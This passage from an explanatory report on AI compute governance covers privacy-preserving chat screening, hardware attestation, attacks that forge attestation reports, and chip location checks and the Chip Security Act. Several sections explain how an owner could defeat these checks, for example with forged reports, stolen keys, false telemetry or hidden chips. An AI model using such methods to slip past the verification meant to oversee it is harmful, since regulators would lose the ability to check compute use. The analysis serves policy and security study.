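Much of the technology already exists. Gloria Z reports that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company called Tinfoil use similar designs to stop themselves from seeing users' data. Ansari expects that AI companies could run their models this way within about two to three years, and thinks product decisions are a bigger obstacle than missing technology. As of May 2026, none of the four providers in the taxonomy offered this through their developer interfaces. Zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model produced an answer would require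 less trust in hardware, but Ansari thinks they need five to ten more years of research.

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments, and Gloria Z describes other weaknesses that would matter even if the hardware were secure. The timing and volume of traffic can reveal who is using the system. A company might route one person's messages to a machine that has been tampered with, though publishing every version of the software would make this harder to hide. An operator could also start a second isolated area without classifiers on the same machine, and the auditor would not discover it by checking the first.

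If the system can only close the account of someone it identifies as making a nerve agent, that person can go elsewhere, but if it alerts the police, somebody will read the chat. The promise that nobody reads the chats can then hold for most users but not for everyone whose messages the system confirms as dangerous, and in the example more than half of the messages it confirms each day would be innocent. People whose accounts it closed by mistake would also need a way to appeal by showing their chats to a human.

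### How short is the step to ordinary surveillance?

Some online commenters on the proposal thought nobody should build such a system. One argued that monitoring that protects privacy is only a short step from monitoring that destroys it, and that people who want to spy on everyone would take that step. The commenter compared it to efforts to keep children off the internet, and said that government agencies and other supporters of surveillance had overwhelmed the people there who wanted to protect privacy. Another pointed out that companies have used trusted hardware for decades to enforce copy protection against the wishes of the computer's owner.

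Apple faced a similar objection in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other things, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

A company that keeps the text of its users' chats in ordinary logs can search them for something new at any time without telling anyone. Under Gloria Z's design, the company would first have to change the software, which would change its fingerprint, and users' apps could refuse to connect. This is a real obstacle to spying in secret, but it would do little to stop a government that openly passed a law requiring the change, since the apps would then have to accept the new fingerprint or stop working.

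Even a visible change might be hard to interpret. A classifier is a trained model, and a company can't publish exactly what it flags without helping people evade it. The new fingerprint would show that the classifier had changed, but not that it now flagged questions about a protest. Independent testers could send it harmless political messages to see which it flagged, but they would probably miss a change aimed at a few names or phrases.

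Whether the system is worth building depends mostly on what it replaces. It would be a clear improvement for people whose chats are now stored in readable logs, provided the company also got rid of the logs. But it would add a scanner to a private service that doesn't currently screen messages. The objection is much stronger in that case, especially if a law required every service to install one.

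Ansari's taxonomy also gives reason to doubt how much a verifier would gain from watching everyone. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but only six were adequate against a moderately capable user and three against one with the resources of a state. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company. Many criminals are careless, and monitoring would still catch them, but the people with the most to hide are the most likely to escape it. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

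### What it costs to keep less

A verifier can limit these dangers by collecting only what it needs, which privacy lawyers call data minimisation. In the hypothetical data centre, the regulator's only rule concerned the computation used for training, so it needs records of chip-hours but not prompts. It could also limit identity checks to customers that rent enough chips to break the rule. But the regulator has to know in advance which questions it will need to answer. If it later suspects that a tenant used a model to design a pathogen, records of chip-hours won't help it find out.

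Aggregation means reporting totals for groups instead of records of individuals. A company might tell a regulator how many messages about biology it flagged last month and how many accounts it closed. A sudden fall in these numbers could reveal that a safeguard had stopped working. But the regulator couldn't identify anyone from the totals, and would have to trust the company's count unless it could inspect a random sample. Totals for small groups can also leak secrets. If three tenants share a building and a competitor knows how many chips two of them rent, the competitor can subtract those from the building's total to find how many the third rents.

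Deleting records quickly limits what a thief or a court can get, but investigations often start late. The earliest break-ins that Anthropic found in its test runs were about three months old, so a 30-day limit would have destroyed the evidence of them. A company could delete most records quickly and keep records longer only for accounts that somebody has a specific reason to investigate. The deal that ended the ChatGPT order was similar, preserving new output only from agreed accounts. This approach still fails when nobody suspects an account until its records have been deleted.

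If a warrant is required, the company keeps the records until a judge finds good reason to suspect a particular person. This slows the verifier down and prevents it from discovering misuse that nobody suspects. In the example, the thousand dangerous messages would go unnoticed unless other evidence pointed to their senders.

A warrant requirement for the police would not have protected the ChatGPT users either, because the newspapers seeking their chats were private parties in a civil case. Legislators could extend the protection to civil cases by requiring litigants to show a specific need before they get the chats of people who aren't involved in the lawsuit. That requirement would also make it harder for a newspaper with a good claim to prove it.

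## What does hardware attestation reveal, and what happens when it fails?

Several of the safeguards described so far, including the private screening of chats and remote checks on a data centre's chips, depend on attestation. Even a genuine report can reveal more than the verifier needs or give someone power over which software people may run, and a forged one misleads everyone who relies on it.

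### From the factory to a decision

Suppose the regulator of the hypothetical data centre wants to confirm that a server is running a metering program, which records how much computing each job uses. Attestation starts at the factory, where the chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia describes a chain of such certificates for one of its network switches. A company-wide root key certifies a key at headquarters, which certifies a key for each manufacturing facility, and the facility keys certify the individual devices.

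When the server starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the next layer before running it. In an example from the IETF, code built permanently into the device measures the startup program, which measures the core of the operating system. The operating system could then measure the metering program. Altering a program changes its fingerprint, and the altered program can't falsify its fingerprint because the previous layer records it before the program runs.

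The regulator then sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. Without the nonce, the owner could save a report, replace the software, and later send the old report. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the regulator asked for it. But the measurements may date from the last startup, so they might not reveal that someone has since broken into the running program.

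To check the report, the regulator traces the chip's certificate back to the chip maker's root key, confirms that nobody has revoked (cancelled) it, and verifies the signature and the nonce. It also compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints of software it accepts. It then has to act on the result, perhaps by accepting the meter's records or sending an inspector. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that sets standards for this hardware, points out that attestation doesn't improve security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the software is any good unless someone has audited the code or published it for others to inspect.

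The regulator can hand most of the checking to a service. Nvidia runs one for its AI chips, along with services that supply reference values and list revoked certificates. Intel offers a way to check Nvidia's chips locally, but that method still relies on Nvidia for the reference values and the status of certificates. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's protection for data on its AI chips works only with a processor that has similar protection, from a company such as Intel or AMD. The regulator therefore usually has to trust at least two companies.

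| Party | What it can learn | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Which chips and software versions a server uses | The chip makers, and whoever supplies the reference values |
| Data centre owner | When the regulator checks, and what it asks for | The regulator to keep the details secret, and the chip maker not to revoke keys unfairly |
| Cloud customer or user | Whether the server runs the promised software | The chip makers, and whoever inspected the software |
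| Chip maker | Which chips someone is checking and when, if it runs a live service | Its own factories, which install the keys |

The software versions in an attestation report show an attacker which known flaws to try. A report might also include the number of times a machine has restarted, which an attacker could use to confirm that an attempt to crash it had worked. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026), a draft standard, addresses "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a verifier demands information that the device's owner would rather not give. Under the draft, a device would encrypt sensitive details so that only verifiers on its trusted list could read them. The verifier would then pass on a short answer, such as "baseline satisfied", though it would still see the details itself.

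### Tracking a machine by its key

Anyone who receives two reports signed with the same fixed key knows they came from the same machine. Suppose a competitor rents 1,000 chips from the hypothetical data centre, records their keys, and rents another 1,000 a month later. If the owner assigns chips at random and 100 of them appear in both batches, the competitor can estimate that the owner has about 10,000 chips for rent.

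Researchers first worked on this problem for personal computers, where recognising the machine often means recognising the person. Many PCs contain a small security chip, called a trusted platform module (TPM), that can sign attestation reports. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes an unsatisfactory solution in which the manufacturer puts the same key in every TPM, making them impossible to tell apart. But if someone extracted and published that key, any fake TPM could pass as genuine.

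The Trusted Computing Group's first design instead used an intermediary, which would check a TPM's permanent key and certify a temporary one for the TPM to show the verifier. The intermediary had to take part in every transaction, so it had to be both always online and very secure. If it shared its records with the verifier, the verifier could identify the machine.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) proposed a method that the Trusted Computing Group adopted instead. Each TPM has a secret number, *f*, and an issuer such as the manufacturer signs *f* without learning it. When a verifier asks for a report, the TPM proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on *f*. The verifier learns that a genuine TPM is answering, but not which one.

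The TPM also has to send a pseudonym, *N* = *ζ*<sup>*f*</sup>, where *ζ* is a number that can be derived from the verifier's name. Only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number is kept. For example, suppose *f* is 5 and the prime is 23. If the regulator's *ζ* is 2, it sees the pseudonym 9 every time, because 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. If a customer's *ζ* is 3, it sees 13 every time, because 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13. They can't tell by comparing records that they have dealt with the same machine. Anyone could find *f* here by trying every possibility, but the numbers used in practice have hundreds of digits.

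The pseudonym also helps catch stolen keys. If someone publishes a stolen *f*, a verifier can calculate the pseudonym that *f* would produce and reject any machine that sends it. If the same pseudonym appears too often, the verifier may suspect that several machines are sharing one key.

Because of this anonymity, nobody, not even the issuer, can find out which machine sent a false report. A thief who keeps a stolen key private and uses it sparingly will probably escape notice. The TPM can choose a random *ζ* for each report so that even a single verifier can't link them, but then the verifier can't detect an overused key either. Camenisch also notes that malicious software on the computer can destroy the anonymity by adding an identifier to every message the TPM sends.

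A similar scheme could let an AI regulator count chips without identifying them. If the data centre returned 20,000 different pseudonyms, the regulator would know that at least 20,000 genuine keys were in use. But it couldn't compare the chips with export records or a list of stolen hardware, and location checks generally need to identify the chip. Customers sometimes want machines to have fixed identities too. The Trusted Computing Group describes cloud customers using serial numbers to confirm that their work is running on the machine they were promised. Large data centres will therefore probably keep fixed identities, in which case privacy depends on limiting who sees them.

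### Who decides which software may run

Whoever sets the reference values decides which programs pass the check. If the regulator accepts only three training programs, a tenant that wrote its own will fail even if it has done nothing wrong.

Many programmers feared something like this in the early 2000s, when an industry alliance that included Intel, IBM and Microsoft was promoting security chips for PCs. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to build Windows features around similar hardware. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, warned that a company could use the technology to make documents unreadable in a rival's word processor. Supporters replied that it would protect people from viruses and that owners could switch it off. But websites and banks might then refuse to deal with the computer.

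In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. A person sitting at their own computer could make it attest to software it wasn't running. Attestation would still reveal changes that a virus had made without the owner's knowledge, but no outside company could use it to dictate the owner's choice of software. This might have worked well for home computers, but it would make attestation useless for AI verification, because the regulator is checking the computer's owner.

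Microsoft scaled back Palladium over the next few years. TPMs became common, but the general lockout of rival PC software that critics feared mostly didn't happen.

The argument returned in 2023, when Google proposed Web Environment Integrity. It would have let websites request signed evidence about a visitor's browser and device, to help them spot bots and advertising fraud. EFF's *WEI?* predicted that some sites would block anyone without an "approved" operating system and browser, and noted that Google employees had acknowledged the proposal would make things harder for new browsers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objects in *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) that whoever issued the evidence would have decided which operating systems were acceptable.

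Google had planned a safeguard called a holdback, in which the browser would have left out the evidence perhaps 5% or 10% of the time, even on an approved device. A site that refused everyone without evidence would then have turned away many ordinary visitors. But in September 2023 Google acknowledged at a meeting of the web's main standards body that the holdback didn't go far enough. According to the minutes from W3C (2023), neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it.

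Google dropped the proposal that November, and its *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced a narrower feature for media shown inside Android apps. Apple had already released its own attestation scheme. A news report quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (mjtsai, 2023) called Apple's scheme arguably less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's Safari browser than Google's Chrome. That reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because Nvidia supplies most of the leading chips.

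Citing Google's proposal, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards, argued more generally that open services shouldn't require visitors to use particular software (IAB, 2023). It said such requirements would lock people into a few products and make security research harder. It accepted that attestation is valuable for services that deliberately restrict access, such as a company's internal network.

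The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group that promotes trusted execution environments, replied that the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) had gone too far. Attestation can detect unpatched software, protect programs from malware, and remove the need to trust a cloud company with customers' data. The consortium argued that the harm comes from particular policies, not from attestation. The IAB's *Response to the Confidential Computing Consortium on Attestation and the Open Internet* (2024) agreed that attestation has many good uses, but said that nobody had yet clearly defined what separates them from the risky ones.

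The same mechanism can serve very different policies, as the consortium says. But a policy is much easier to change than a billion devices, so it can be reasonable to object to a mechanism before anyone has misused it.

The board's objection applies only weakly to inspecting a large AI developer's data centre, because the data centre is not an open service. It would apply much more strongly if a similar rule were extended to every computer that can run AI, including those of people who modify openly available models. Ounsworth and Tschofenig similarly think that demanding details about a device's maker and model can be appropriate inside a data centre, but warn that on the open internet it could lead to forced obsolescence. The regulator could also limit its own power by checking only the metering program and letting tenants run whatever they like alongside it.

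### When the report is forged

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere announced TEE.fail, an attack that let them forge attestation reports. They needed less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

A forged report can deceive both regulators and users. If the regulator asks whether the meter is running, the owner can send a convincing report from a server that has no meter. If a user's app asks for a report before sending a private chat, a forged one will lead the app to encrypt the chat and send it to a machine whose operator can read it. The user may be worse off than with no attestation, because people reveal more when they think nobody is looking.

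*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration of WireTap, an attack announced a month before TEE.fail. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on this hardware for privacy, and obtained one of the network's central secrets. The researchers recommended that such networks restrict who can add a trusted machine.

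Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated the company's position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) took the same position and said the company planned no fix. Schneier objected that a person with physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to guard against. A commenter on his post argued that the technology mainly protects against malicious software on the same machine, and that a processor can hardly protect an entire server from physical tampering.

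Chip makers are entitled to limit what they promise, but buyers tend not to hear about the limits. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a RAND guide, repeats one company's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access".

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar had found a weakness in how users connect to attested servers. The attestation report shows which software is running but not which server the user has reached, so an attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

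In September, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) described another physical attack. In November, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported two attacks on AMD's protection, one of which also let a dishonest cloud company forge reports.

Vendors and standards bodies have only partly responded. An IETF working group is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, to its new standards for attested connections. AMD began releasing extra protections against a different physical attack in December 2025, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still classed that attack as out of scope. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to replace SGX, its older form of protection, with TDX. TEE.fail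 worked against both, so the switch alone won't solve the problem.

### When the prover owns the building

Attacks that need physical access are less of a worry for ordinary cloud customers, because strangers can't easily get into a large data centre and the cloud company has little reason to attack a random customer's server. But in AI verification, the data centre's owner is often the party under suspicion, and it can let its own technicians in whenever it chooses, for as long as they need. Attestation is therefore weakest in the situation where a regulator would most like to rely on it.

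The regulator could make cheating take more work by requiring every server to answer with its own key, so that the owner couldn't use one stolen key for the whole building. But this might not be much of an obstacle, because WireTap took under 45 minutes. At that rate, one person could hide 2,000 chips housed in 250 servers in less than five working weeks.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it manages, so that an attacker who has tampered with a server elsewhere can't pass it off as one of them. The IETF's architecture similarly lets a verifier accept only the devices on its list, instead of everything a manufacturer has made. These measures would protect the users of an honest cloud company from an impostor, but they wouldn't help a regulator that suspects the cloud company, because the company would be vouching for its own machines.

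Checks that don't need a trusted chip avoid this weakness but have other drawbacks. A regulator that still relies on attestation has to make physical tampering harder, or at least easier to detect.

### Seals, guards and a second key

A tamper-evident enclosure is a case or seal that shows whether someone has opened it. An inspector who visits every few months could look for broken seals without reading any data, so this remedy exposes few secrets. But servers need repairs, and if 5% of the 20,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to open a sealed server almost three times a day. Someone would have to witness each repair and apply a new seal. The inspector would also discover tampering only at the next visit, when the owner may already have been sending false reports for months.

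Some of the devices that banks use to store keys go further and erase the keys when they detect tampering. A server built this way would be harder to cheat with, but an accident during maintenance could leave an honest owner with an expensive machine that can no longer prove anything.

Guards can prevent tampering. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the machine that performs an audit, because a developer hosting it might forge the results and a malicious host might steal the developer's secrets. A large cloud company could be the host, since its data centres are tightly controlled and often in undisclosed locations. This is practical for testing one model on a few servers, but it doesn't work for monitoring a whole training run, because the chips are already in the developer's building. The developer also has to send its model to the host, and it may be hard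 to find a cloud company that both the United States and China consider neutral.

The alternative is to post inspectors permanently at the developer's site. They could watch the servers day and night, but they might also see other things the developer wants to keep secret.

With several independent roots of trust, a regulator would not have to trust any single company's key alone. It might require two signed reports, one that relies on the chip maker's key and another from a device made by a different party. If an owner has a 10% chance of defeating each one, and the two chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of defeating both.

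Involving two companies is not enough to get this benefit. Nvidia's chips already depend on a processor from another maker, but if the owner needs to defeat only one of the two parts, the chance of success rises to 19%. The chances of defeating each part also have to be unrelated, and TEE.fail affected several companies' products at once. A second device would have to work quite differently from the first, and would ideally sit where the owner's technicians couldn't easily reach it.

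Current products differ in whether they allow a second root of trust. On one family of security components, Nvidia supports only its own certificates. But Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that one of its network processors, BlueField-3, has slots for customers' own certificates. A second root of trust therefore seems technically feasible, but it would also let another organisation make a chip fail attestation when it should pass, by mistake or on purpose.

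### Cancelling a stolen key

If a verifier learns that someone has stolen a chip's key, the chip maker can revoke the chip's certificate. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a live service that verifiers can use to check the status of a device's certificate. Revocation is cheaper than posting guards, and unlike a seal, it can protect verifiers everywhere at once.

But nobody can revoke a key without knowing it was stolen, and an owner who steals keys from its own servers has a strong incentive to hide the theft. Revoking one key also doesn't fix the flaw, so the owner can steal another from the next server. The chip maker could revoke the keys of every affected chip, but thousands of honest owners would then fail their checks too.

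A live service can also leak information. Each request identifies a certificate, so the chip maker could learn which data centre a regulator was interested in and when. Verifiers could avoid this by regularly downloading the full list of revoked certificates, though their list would sometimes be a few days old. They also need a rule for when the service is unavailable. If they accept reports anyway, a cheat can benefit from blocking the service. If they reject all reports, a technical failure at the chip maker could make every data centre appear to be cheating.

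The power to revoke keys can also be abused. A government could order a chip maker on its territory to revoke the certificates of a rival country's data centre. The chips would then fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with them, and other verifiers couldn't tell whether the certificates had been revoked for fraud or for political reasons. A mistake could have the same effect. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions.

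The harm depends on what happens after a failed check. If the chips need a valid attestation to keep running, whoever controls revocation can switch them off. If a failure only leads to an inspection, an honest owner has a chance to show that the hardware is genuine, but has to let an inspector into the building.

A treaty could require each revocation to have a second party's approval, a published reason and a right of appeal. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that attestation results can already include a reason for some revoked certificates. But if a key really was stolen, waiting for an appeal before revoking it would give the thief more time to use it. A verifier could instead immediately mark the key as disputed and stop relying on reports signed with it, but leave the affected chips running until someone has inspected them.

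## Is chip location checking a tracker, a backdoor or a kill switch?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers get some of them there anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed this was happening (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Attestation could help, because a chip that can sign a report about its software can also sign a message that helps a verifier work out where the chip is.

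American lawmakers who want chip location checks see them as a way to catch smugglers. The Chinese government has treated them as a possible backdoor, and Nvidia has warned against kill switches. The three partly disagree about risk, but much of the dispute comes from using one name for several different functions.

### Two ways to watch a chip and two ways to control it

Location reporting shows a verifier where a chip is. Workload reporting shows what the chip is doing, which could mean only how busy it is, or which program it is running. Neither lets the verifier control the chip.

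A performance limit restricts what a chip can do. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had a program that removed it altogether. For AI chips, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, considered a limit called a fixed set, in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The owner could run small jobs normally but couldn't join thousands of chips together to train a very large model.

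A kill switch, or remote shutdown, stops a machine completely. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Ukraine and sent some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. GPS showed where the machines had gone, but without the lock the thieves could still have used them.

A chip can combine these functions. In geofencing, for example, it slows down or stops when it leaves a permitted area.

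A backdoor is a hidden way past a product's security, and it could serve any of the four functions. A location check would be a backdoor if it were kept secret from the buyer, even if it reported only the chip's country. A flaw in a check that the buyer knows about and can inspect might also give an attacker a way in, but that wouldn't make the check a backdoor.

### Measuring distance by delay

A verifier can check a chip's location without a GPS receiver, which would work badly inside a data centre. Instead, a reference server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back.

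Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the chip seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster. The method is therefore good at showing that a chip is still near where it should be.

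Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in mainland China or Hainan. It could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but a regulator that only wants to keep chips out of China may not care which country it is in.

Real networks make the estimate less precise. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 300 km from Singapore, but if the cable between them is 450 km long, the round trip takes 4.5 milliseconds. If network equipment adds another 2 milliseconds, the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 650 km. Heavy traffic might delay the reply to 25 milliseconds, which would be consistent with a chip in Hainan, so a slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling. Since traffic can only add delay, the verifier can ask many times and use the fastest reply.

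Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a long radio link could keep a chip farther away than the limit calculated from fibre speed. Using the higher speed in the calculation would fix this, but a 10-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km. Measuring delay also doesn't stop an owner from faking a location with a stolen signing key.

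More reference servers locate a chip more precisely. Suppose one server shows that the chip is within 600 km of it, and a second server 1,000 km away shows the same. A circle of that radius around each server covers about 1.1 million square kilometres, but the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 90,000 square kilometres that is at most 200 km wide. A third server could shrink this area further.

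Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that far through fibre and back, so even a small delay inside the server would make the result inaccurate.

An area 20 miles across may contain only one large data centre. Repeated checks that place chips within an area that size would show when a cloud company moved 3,000 chips to a new city, perhaps before it announced the site. A verifier can avoid collecting this information by using only enough servers to establish that a chip is outside China.

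Even a perfectly accurate location check does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check.

### How an optional tool became compulsory

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The department could also have kept a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

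The bill also ordered a study of other mechanisms, including workload checks and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Within two years of completing the study, the department would have had to require any mechanisms the Commerce Secretary judged appropriate. The bill would therefore have required only a tracker at first, but the department could have added the other functions later without another vote in Congress.

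A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, added a clause saying that nothing in the Act directed the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the clause didn't forbid the department to require such a mechanism.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

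Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied it in a statement published on 5 August, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers would find and exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected a comparison with the features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls.

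That distinction allowed for a voluntary tool. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that customers could install to monitor their chips and that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

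In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do the tracking, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

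Foster's account is one politician's recollection, and he supports the bill. The association and Nvidia may also have had different things in mind, because the association represents many other companies and the feasibility of a location check depends on how accurate and how hard to cheat it has to be. But Nvidia soon made it hard to believe that no useful check was possible.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes the tool as largely opt-in until then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already relayed a report that cloud companies there had to join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

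Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Nvidia's aim of helping to combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia was also under political pressure at the time. Three days after the announcement, senators questioned its CEO, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

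### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 9 December, but it is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text contains the Act and two other bills on exports to China, and that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days.

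In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a substantially revised version of the Act as an amendment to the House defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days. The department could accept inspections of data centres, statements from trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for, replies to a reference server, or other methods that work well enough. It could also require different methods in different regions.

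The June version excludes chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres. It doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to hardware, and it keeps the clause on kill switches. Its study of further mechanisms no longer mentions workload checks or ways of changing a chip's functions, but still covers "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The department could still record where each exported chip is and who is using it.

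Some people think the Act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an earlier House version calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. A smuggler who knows that inspectors come every January can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is advancing.

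### What Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia

Fleet Intelligence reports much more than location, because Nvidia originally built it to help data centres find faults and use their chips efficiently. Antipov (2026), in *Маячок в видеокарте?*, explains that the cloud company installs a small monitoring program on its servers. The program sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, including each chip's temperature, power use and memory state, how busy its processing units are, and details of its drivers and network connections.

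The tool supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20, but without attestation a dishonest operator can more easily feed it false readings.

Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it works out a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the company uses server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement will begin. The company also hasn't said when the requirement will apply to chips it has already sold, or whether it can track older generations.

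Nvidia therefore receives the data, and cloud companies can use the results in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The cloud companies' tenants have less say. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, recommends that tenants clarify with their provider how the service affects them.

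The telemetry Antipov lists does not include a tenant's programs or data. But power use and activity can reveal that a large training job is running, so Fleet Intelligence reports some information about workloads as well as location, even if Nvidia never uses the readings to identify workloads.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this data. A supplier that can see how busy its customers' chips are knows roughly how badly they need more, which could help it negotiate prices. There is no evidence that Nvidia uses the data this way, but a cloud company might reasonably want a contract that forbids it.

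Nvidia says the agent is read-only, so it can collect readings but can't switch a chip off remotely. Customers can check its public source code for a shutdown command, but they can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way. The public code also doesn't cover Nvidia's firmware and drivers, though the concern that those might hide a kill switch predates Fleet Intelligence.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, five times as many as in the hypothetical data centre. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so the tool's coverage is equivalent to less than 3% of that year's shipments.

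Smugglers won't install the agent on stolen chips, so the tool would mostly detect smuggling through missing reports. If a cloud company bought 20,000 chips and only 18,500 of them reported, Nvidia or an inspector could ask to see the other 1,500. Some might be broken or still in their boxes. This works only if someone has a reliable list of which chips should be reporting and follows up when they don't.

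### A chip that needs its licence renewed

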